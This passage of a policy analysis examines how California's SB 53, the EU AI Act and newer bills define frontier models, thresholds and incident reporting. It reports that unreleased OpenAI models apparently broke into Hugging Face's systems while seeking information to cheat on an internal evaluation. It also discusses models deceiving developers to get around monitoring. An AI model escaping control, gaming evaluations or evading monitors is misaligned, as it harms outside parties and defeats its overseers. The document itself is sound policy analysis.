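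SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity is narrower, because it exempts a type of risk and leaves the developer and its model covered. If an intelligence agency used a company's model for hacking operations abroad, the company's safety framework would not have to address the agency's lawful use, but it would still have to address the risk that the model escapes the company's control.

The act does not explain this exclusion. The US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate federal operations, and a company could hardly publish an assessment of secret operations. But the exclusion applies only if the activity is lawful, which state officials without access to classified work would find hard to check.

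### When a developer uses its own model

Developers often use a model themselves before releasing it, for example to write software, run experiments or help train its successor. It is unclear whether the EU act covers this internal use.

Duties for an AI system can begin when a company puts it into service, which under the act includes the company's own use of the system in the EU. A bank that builds a loan-scoring tool for itself is therefore covered. But a general-purpose model is only a component of a system, and its developer's duties begin when the model goes on the market.

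The explanatory text is meant to connect the two. If a developer builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. The same passage adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

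Suppose a company's staff use an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot. The company could call this an internal process, since no customer has access to the model. A regulator could answer that the chatbot would not work without the code. The company's argument would be stronger if the model only designed experiments for its successor, although an accident might be just as dangerous.

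Location also matters, because a developer that uses a model only in San Francisco is not using it in the EU. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which suggests that lawmakers intended to cover at least some of what happens before release. The explanatory text is not binding, so the question may stay open until the EU's Court of Justice decides a case.

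### Why the gap is widest at the frontier

A developer's newest model is usually its most capable, and it normally stays inside the company for weeks or months before anyone else can use it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Rules that begin at release would not yet have applied to Astra.

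By mid-September OpenAI had released Astra, which triggered other duties. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation, which is not a ruling, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation partly concerns summaries that SB 53 requires only when a company makes a model available to others.

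Some of SB 53's duties apply before release. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use, and the developer's regular summaries to the state also cover internal use. But those summaries are not incident reports, so a July break-in might not appear in one until October, and then only if the company had assessed the risk that the break-in revealed.

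### Which part of SB 53 left the incident out

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the break-in to fall short of SB 53's reporting threshold. The law might have excluded the incident because of the models' training compute, their stage of development or the amount of harm.

Compute is the hardest test to check from outside. There appears to be no public compute figure for the two OpenAI models. If both were below the compute threshold, OpenAI had no duty to report. But OpenAI later asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training and evaluation, which would be an odd remedy if its models had been exempt for using too little compute. The compute test may matter more for Anthropic's incident, since most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were below the threshold.

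Being unreleased should not have exempted the models. Under the text in AGORA, a developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", whether or not it has released them. The state's reporting system must also record whether the incident was associated with internal use. The reporting duty is not limited to deployed models, although one of the legislature's opening findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts".

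The act leaves a small gap during training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model escaped after 8 × 10^25 operations of a planned 3 × 10^26, the company would be covered, but the model arguably would not be a frontier model yet. This probably did not matter for OpenAI's two models, which were far enough along that the company was testing them.

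The harm requirement is a much better explanation. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | What the law also requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters without permission | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm near this scale |
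| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Apparent loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to provoke the deception | Arguable |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The models' break-in appears to have been both, but it did too little damage to meet the definition.

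The law requires a developer to report a loss of control that causes an injury, even one as minor as a broken finger. If nobody is hurt and no deception is involved, the developer has to report property losses only when they exceed $1 billion. Stolen data can count toward that total because the act includes intangible property. Quiroz-Gutierrez makes the law sound broader than it is by describing it as requiring reports when loss of control leads to "injuries or damages".

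Deception is the only route that requires no injury or damage, and it is harder to rule out. Getting past a security control is not necessarily deceptive, but the models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, which can mislead whoever set it. The law's exception for evaluations applies only if OpenAI designed that evaluation to provoke such behaviour.

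Someone would then have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A successful attack on an outside company is some evidence that it did, but the standard has no numerical threshold, and the developer is the first to apply it. A strict regulator could have argued that OpenAI owed a report, even though the state concluded that it did not.

The best reading of the statute is therefore that the break-in did not have to be reported because it did too little harm. Public accounts differ on why the rules did not cover it. Constantin cites Politico's report that the incident fell outside the existing disclosure and enforcement rules, which is consistent with that reading, but OpenAI's request made the models' stage of development sound like the problem. We can't tell from California's autumn review which explanation is right, because it led to recommendations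 for both wider incident reporting and testing from training onwards.

### The state's lawsuit

California acted once it knew about the break-in, even though there was no duty to report it. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that his office then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks. By then OpenAI had revealed more rogue activity by its AI agents, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* linked the subpoena to a series of incidents.

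In November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the break-in, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. A lawsuit can lead a company to improve its security, but it comes after the damage and depends on the state finding out. If OpenAI had said nothing, officials might have had to rely on Hugging Face, a whistleblower or a journalist.

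### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

The most important part of the request may be its definition of a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", conduct would qualify without any injury or minimum amount of damage. SB 53's present definition of an incident would have excluded the Hugging Face break-in even if the law had been extended to models in training.

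The definition is also narrow and might not cover a model that wiped a company's servers without exposing any data, or one that deceived its own developer. Monitoring alone would not inform the state, so lawmakers would also have to require developers to report what they found.

Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that OpenAI may be able to afford such rules more easily than its competitors. OpenAI acknowledged that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that has already paid for security has an interest in making its rivals do the same.

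That is a reason to examine the details of the proposal, but not to reject it. If legislators kept the compute threshold, the rules would not affect start-ups whose models are all below it. Legislators could also exempt smaller companies above the threshold from the most expensive security requirements. Reporting a break-in at another company costs little for a developer of any size.

### Wiener's comparison with SB 1047

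Wiener, who wrote both bills, said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The two bills defined incidents differently. SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Such an incident could be a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls.

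Four invented incidents show how the definitions differ. Each model is above the relevant compute and cost thresholds. Only the model in the third row deceives its developer.

| Invented incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's definition | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model breaks into another company's network and copies customer records | No | Yes | Probably |
| An unreleased model wipes another company's servers, costing it $200 million, but exposes no data | No | Doubtful | Probably |
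| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors during ordinary internal work | If catastrophic risk materially increases | No | If the risk of critical harm demonstrably increases |
| A developer loses control of a model operating a laboratory robot, which breaks a technician's arm | Yes | No | If the risk of critical harm demonstrably increases |

Wiener's comparison is fair on this point, since SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill's test was a standard open to interpretation, and OpenAI could have argued that the incident revealed an existing danger without increasing it. SB 53's requirement of death or bodily injury is easier to apply, but a developer may have nothing to report until someone gets hurt.

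Each definition in the table misses something that another covers. A legislature could combine them and require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, injures someone or materially increases catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access is a fairly clear test. It also fits the reason for exempting research, which is that experiments deserve an exemption when they harm no outsiders. That may no longer be true once a model breaks into an outsider's system.

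A broader duty could overwhelm the state with reports if it covered every failed escape attempt in a laboratory. Developers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they might test less if they had to file a report each time they succeeded. Limiting the duty to events that reach external systems would avoid most of these problems. Even 60 such incidents a year would mean little more than one report a week.

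### The Carnegie report and the Governor's proposals

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report of 10 November by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains why gaps in incident reporting are a problem for SB 53 in particular. The law mostly leaves companies to manage their own risks. In return, they must give the government evidence it can check and use to write later rules. This arrangement is weaker when nobody has to report an incident, because officials may never see the evidence they need.

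The report notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and consequential. It concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have connections to the organisations involved: one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These connections could have influenced the report, but its conclusion would mean more scrutiny for the two companies and more work for the office.

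Newsom had already ordered state agencies on 18 September to draft new safety rules, and had revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" for shutting models down (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Executive Order N-9-26 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*) asked for recommendations on expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent verification and auditors who work inside AI companies.

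The results came out on 18 November, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), the recommendations include:

- independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- wider reporting of safety incidents
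- verified procedures for containing risks
- state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency
- power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

Testing during training could reveal a dangerous ability before a model escapes, while wider reporting would help officials learn from an escape that testing failed to prevent. A shutdown power depends on the reporting rules, because officials can't use it on a model they don't know about.

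The recommendations also call for independent oversight and baseline safety standards for "all AI developers". Taken literally, this would drop SB 53's compute and revenue tests and cover a student training a small model on a laptop. Legislators will presumably exempt some developers, but then they will need a new rule for deciding who is covered. A light duty to report break-ins could apply very widely, because most small developers would never have one to report. Independent testing throughout training is expensive, so that requirement would need to cover fewer developers.

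New York and Illinois have also passed incident-reporting rules, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. If California widened its rule, a developer might have to report a break-in to California but not to the other two states until they changed theirs. This would make compliance harder, but it would be better than no state receiving a report.

None of the November proposals is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, as Moses points out, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could bring that date forward with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. Until the law changes, a developer whose unreleased model breaks into another company's systems will have no clear duty under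 SB 53 to report the break-in to California, unless someone is hurt or the damage exceeds $1 billion.

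## Autumn 2026: frontier models trained below the line

California would not learn about a model through wider incident reporting if the model was trained with too little compute for SB 53 to cover it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, to train most of the Claude models it released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". In many cases, he added, it had used considerably less.

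Kaplan was responding with Anthropic's data to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published data on how OpenAI's models improved during the first stage of training. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, and noted that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. He was not writing about the scope of laws.

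Those estimates show how hard it is to check a model's compute from outside the company. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates compute from facts such as a model's price, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. After the disclosure, he concluded that several of those models were probably below 10^26. A regulator without Anthropic's records might have made the same mistake and assumed that the law covered those models.

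Nesov was commenting on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that passes on a clarification that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. The models therefore fall below the line even when the stages that have grown most since 2024 are counted.

The disclosure does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones SB 53 exempts. The word "most" also suggests that at least one exceeded 10^26. Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did. Anthropic had expected to move further above the line than this. In a March 2025 statement on Willison's (2025) blog, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger.

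### What one larger model changes

SB 53 sets no date on which a company stops being a frontier developer. If Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, it keeps that status when it releases a smaller one, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

That matters less than it sounds, because most of the duties refer to particular models. A large developer might have one model trained with more than 10^26 operations and then release a better one trained with 6 × 10^25.

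| Duty under SB 53 | What it depends on | Does it reach the better, smaller model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts and risk summaries on release | The model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | The model | No, though the company may report voluntarily |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The company, for its frontier models | No |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The company, for its frontier models | Only if the company chooses to include it |
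| Let employees report dangers | The company | Partly |

The last duty protects employees whichever model they work on. But the act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so an employee who warned only about the smaller model might not be protected.

If a company writes its framework to cover every model it makes, its duty to follow the published framework arguably extends to its smaller models. But the company could avoid that duty for them by rewriting the framework.

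A competitor that released an identical model but had never trained a larger one would have no duties, not even to write a framework. The law would treat the two companies differently because one had trained a larger model that it was not releasing.

The EU act gives a different result because its line is lower and applies to each model separately. The provider of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would normally have the systemic-risk duties even if it had never built anything larger.

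### How quickly the line goes out of date

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes C operations today should take C ÷ 6^t after t years. A result that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

This is much faster than the estimate that critics of SB 1047 could cite in 2024, a doubling every nine months, or an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. At the newer rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, would have taken only about 4.6 × 10^23 operations by October 2026.

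By the same formula, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 15 months of progress. California's Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold in January, the legislature could pass it that autumn, and it could take effect the following January. By then the compute needed for a given level of capability would have fallen by another factor of six.

How much this matters depends on what lawmakers are worried about. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall sixfold a year to keep covering models that have it. If they fear abilities that no model has yet shown, the threshold needs to fall only if the most advanced models take less compute to train. Developers can use an efficiency gain to train an equally capable model with less compute or to train a better one, and many do both. Kaplan's disclosure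 shows that some frontier models now fall below the American threshold, which is a problem whichever fear the legislature had in mind.

The sixfold figure is an average and may not apply to small training runs, because many improvements work better at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which a design that activates only part of a model for each token improves efficiency by a tenth at 10^20 operations but fourfold at 10^25. A start-up that copied such a method on a small budget would gain much less than Anthropic does. The sixfold figure is therefore more reliable for runs just below the present threshold than for runs a thousand times smaller.

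The precision of the numbers used in training also affects the count. Chips can work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but faster to process. Nesov notes that older chips usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. SB 53 counts every operation equally, so two developers could use the same chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

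Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had the best hacking-related scores of any open model (one released as a free download), and that closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier. At a rate of sixfold a year, the compute needed to match an older model falls by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. An open model could therefore match one trained with 10^26 operations after using about 3.8 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold but above the European one.

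As with DeepSeek-V3, a law that covered only the leading developers would give officials those months to prepare but impose no duty on the company that released the open model.

### The fight over 10^25

Anthropic had proposed a lower threshold before Kaplan's disclosure. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. The bill classes models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic proposes this threshold for large developers.

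David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, immediately objected to the bill. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. At the end of November he added that the leading models used about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), smaller companies would pay for rules meant for more advanced systems, and rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

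Kaplan's figures undermine the hundredfold gap. If Anthropic trained some models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, those models were less than ten times above 10^25. Sacks may still be right about the very largest training runs, since Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big one will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. But a threshold set just below the largest run would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026.

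His prediction about start-ups would be correct if compute were the only test. Many start-ups can raise the roughly $10 million that Clark estimated a training run of 10^25 operations would cost.

A company-size test removes most of this problem, though the result depends on how the test measures size. If "large" meant more than $500 million in revenue, as in SB 53, a start-up with $20 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and remain exempt from rules reserved for large developers. An established software company with $2 billion in revenue would be covered if it trained the same model for its customers, even if it did little other AI research. Silicon Valley has many such companies, so this part of Sacks's warning has some merit. A test based on spending on AI research would exempt many of them.

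The size test also weakens the claim that the rules would favour rich laboratories, since exempt companies would not pay for compliance. Companies just above the line would have the strongest complaint. If an outside evaluation cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. A company approaching the line might slow its growth or sell itself to a bigger rival. The number of companies near the line matters more than the total number of start-ups, and it should be small at first.

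The law could eventually cover far more of Silicon Valley than it does now, possibly within five years. A revenue threshold fixed in dollars covers more companies as the industry grows, and a fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Updating both thresholds would prevent this, but lawmakers would need to raise the revenue threshold and lower the compute threshold, or at least not raise it.

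Other critics thought the draft was too weak. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Independent evaluators would examine laboratories and their models, and the laboratories could pay the evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the bill would also override some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than a rival federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

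Both sets of critics could be right, because a bill can cover many models and still give officials little power over any of them. Lowering the threshold would put more Claude models under federal rules, so the change does not look like an attempt by Anthropic to escape regulation. But if the federal law also displaced stricter state laws, Anthropic could have fewer duties for some of those models than a state would have imposed.

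Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the company's earlier ideas into legislative language. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company had promised to revise the draft.

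California may lower its threshold before Congress acts. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and lower its training compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. It would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and rejects the claim that such rules favour the leading laboratories, arguing that the rules would burden OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most.

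Under AB 1, a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model in its own right, and every "No" in the table above would have to change. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would still be exempt.

A federal law could undo the change. The draft Great American AI Act, which its sponsors have not formally introduced, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Because the draft copies California's current definitions, it could, if passed unchanged, write the 10^26 threshold into federal law and prevent California from covering frontier models trained below it.

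### Comparing models with the best one

Every compute threshold needs updating, so lawmakers may prefer to measure something else. California's yearly review aims for early notice, simplicity and verifiability, and each alternative meets some of these aims better than others.

| Test | Does the developer know before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from its plans | Yes, apart from disputes over counting | With computing records |
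| Distance from the best model | No | Only with an agreed index | Not if the best model is secret |
| Dangerous abilities | No | No | With access to the model |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, from a forecast | Yes, within one company | With access to the model and an agreed text |
| Research spending | Usually, from its accounts | Depends on what counts as research | With financial and computing records |

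A relative definition would cover any model within a set distance of the best one. Legislators would first need a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of work by Ho and colleagues, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

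Anthropic uses its own version of the index, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and OpenAI's o3 scored 149. If a law covered every model within ten points of the top score, and o3 had the top score, the line would be at 139. The law would cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet and exempt GPT-4.5. If a new model then scored 155, the line would move to 145 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would become exempt, although it would be no less dangerous.

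A relative line therefore limits the number of covered models but does not track how dangerous they are. It would suit a law meant to give officials an early look at new abilities but would be a poor fit for one against weapons of mass destruction, because a model that can help build such a weapon can still do so after a better model appears.

The choice of index matters too. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to notes headed *Epoch AI*. A ten-point gap could mean different things on the two scales. Outsiders could not reproduce the result if the law used a company's private index, but developers could train their models to do badly on the known tests if it used a public one.

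### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability test comes closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a test in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 40% of the assisted group succeeded and only 10% of the others did, the difference would be good evidence that the model was dangerous.

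Such a trial needs recruits, a safe simulation and a finished model, so a developer cannot use it to learn its legal duties before training begins. Lawmakers would also have to decide how large a difference counts, and a small trial might miss a real difference. A company could repeat simpler tests during training, but the model might still gain an important ability in the last stage.

Kaplan does not want to rely on one number. Anthropic proposes combining tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of how well the model can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next system, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outside evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how the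 company divides its compute between activities.

These measures would give a regulator much more information than an operation count. But they are harder to turn into a coverage line, because two companies could score high on different measures and officials would have to decide which was more worrying. They also depend on access that only companies already covered by the law must provide.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult the results could be to verify. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep rivals from learning from it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

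A regulator could see the secret evidence if the law required it, but the public and rival companies could not. This would matter in a dispute over whether officials had treated two developers equally. A company that objected to being covered might also struggle to argue from another company's confidential results.

### Using pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Perplexity expresses the same result more intuitively, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 3 if the probability rises to one in three.

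He wanted laboratories to commit voluntarily to common limits and to pass each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. A law could use the same measure and impose duties on any model with a loss below a certain level. Unlike a compute threshold, this would account for algorithmic progress, because a more efficient method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same.

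Developers would also learn fairly early whether a loss threshold covers their model. They can forecast loss from smaller training runs, and they can measure it before they teach the model to follow instructions or let anyone use it. A compute threshold is still more predictable, because developers choose how much compute to use but can only estimate the resulting loss before training.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a legal threshold. The biggest is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving its pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. A threshold set between their losses would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted o3, the more capable model.

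He also warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety risks. This would be a serious side effect of a coverage line, because developers would have a legal incentive to use the training method that the line doesn't measure.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because each measures it on its own text, and predicting computer code is a different task from predicting novels. OpenAI and Anthropic could report the same loss for models of very different quality. A regulator could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text, but it would have to keep that text out of training data and account for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

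Pachocki himself had raised the problem of comparison and the lack of any clear link between a loss figure and a particular danger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could manipulate the measure. They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be higher than its abilities would suggest.

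Recent figures also leave some doubt about what a change in loss means. Radar Digital reports that METR estimated OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but progress on measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much. Researchers have not agreed on why, and a law that used loss as a stand-in for danger would need an explanation.

### SB 27 and research spending

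California's SB 27 determines which companies it covers mainly by how much they spend. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December, the same day as AB 1, and presented it with Attorney General Rob Bonta (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). It would slow down the leading companies, which is a much heavier burden than asking them for reports, so a mistake in its coverage line would have serious consequences.

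The bill's main restrictions apply to a "very large frontier developer". To qualify, a company must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months, counting compute and pay, and must have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two restrictions, both planned to start on 1 April 2027:

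- The company could use only a set share of its compute for frontier research and development.
- For a set period after it last changed a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, it could not use that model to automate such research.

The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

Like the test Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, this one avoids many of the problems with revenue. It also easily covers the companies it is meant for. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. If half of that went to frontier research, the company would pass $1 billion in less than three weeks.

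The same company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. A billion-dollar test would not have covered it unless its other research costs exceeded $567 million. The test could also miss an efficient newcomer today. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets five laboratories, so its supporters seem willing to accept that gap in order to exempt everyone else.

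A company can usually predict whether it will spend $1 billion, and outsiders can check its claim against its accounts and its suppliers' bills. Deciding which spending counts is harder. Lifland and colleagues count only research on models above 10^25 towards the billion. A company that spent $900 million on research on models above the line and $2.1 billion on smaller ones would fall outside the restrictions, although few companies in the world spend more than that $3 billion total. A company must meet both tests to be covered, so one that never trains a model above 10^25 is exempt however much it spends.

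The waiting period has a similar weakness. A company could obey it for its largest model and immediately use a new model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations for research. Lifland and colleagues think such a model could probably already beat the older, larger models the company was allowed to use.

The sixfold estimate only partly supports that claim. Over six months, it implies that a new model trained with just under 10^25 would match an old one trained with about 2.4 × 10^25. Matching one trained with 10^26 would require efficiency to improve tenfold in six months. Progress may have become that fast in 2026, and some leading models used much less than 10^26, but the claim is more convincing for a long waiting period than for a short one. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing the exemption for smaller models, which would solve the problem without anyone having to know how fast efficiency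 improves. The restriction would still apply only to very large developers, so it would not burden a university.

Independent checks of how companies divide their compute would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research takes effect, and the regulator could not audit companies before then. Each company could also choose how to measure its operations, so one with several kinds of chip could assign its work in whatever way made the research share look smallest.

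A better system seems possible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every job so that auditors can classify the work. They concede that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. That would be accurate enough to catch a company that used twice its permitted share, but it might not show whether a company had spent $980 million or $1.02 billion.

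Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their objections are not attempts to defeat it. They also worry that a large developer could outsource its research to start-ups the restrictions don't cover and benefit from the results. Covering those start-ups would bring back the problem Sacks complained about. A rule against large developers buying or using such research would be narrower, though officials would need to trace where an idea came from.

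### A ban that may cover today's AI

SB 27 might miss companies that matter, while a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar may cover too many. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

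Listing precursors to superintelligence is a way to act in time, because a ban on superintelligence alone would require officials to recognise it, possibly only after a company had built it. But the earlier the warning sign, the more likely an ordinary system already shows it. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A developer that accidentally crosses a reporting threshold has to file some paperwork, but one that accidentally builds a system with a banned trait could be breaking the law just by keeping that system.

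Sanders, one of the bill's sponsors, called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek. Whether a law covers too much depends on its purpose. If the bill is meant to stop advanced development now, covering some existing systems is not necessarily a drafting mistake, because the bill has to cover what the leading companies are already building.

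That argument does not justify banning existing systems that pose no such danger. The list of precursors would have to separate a model that could help design its own successor from one that helps a programmer fix a website, although the same model can now often do both. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most uses of current models alone, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the work AI must do before it counts as improving itself.
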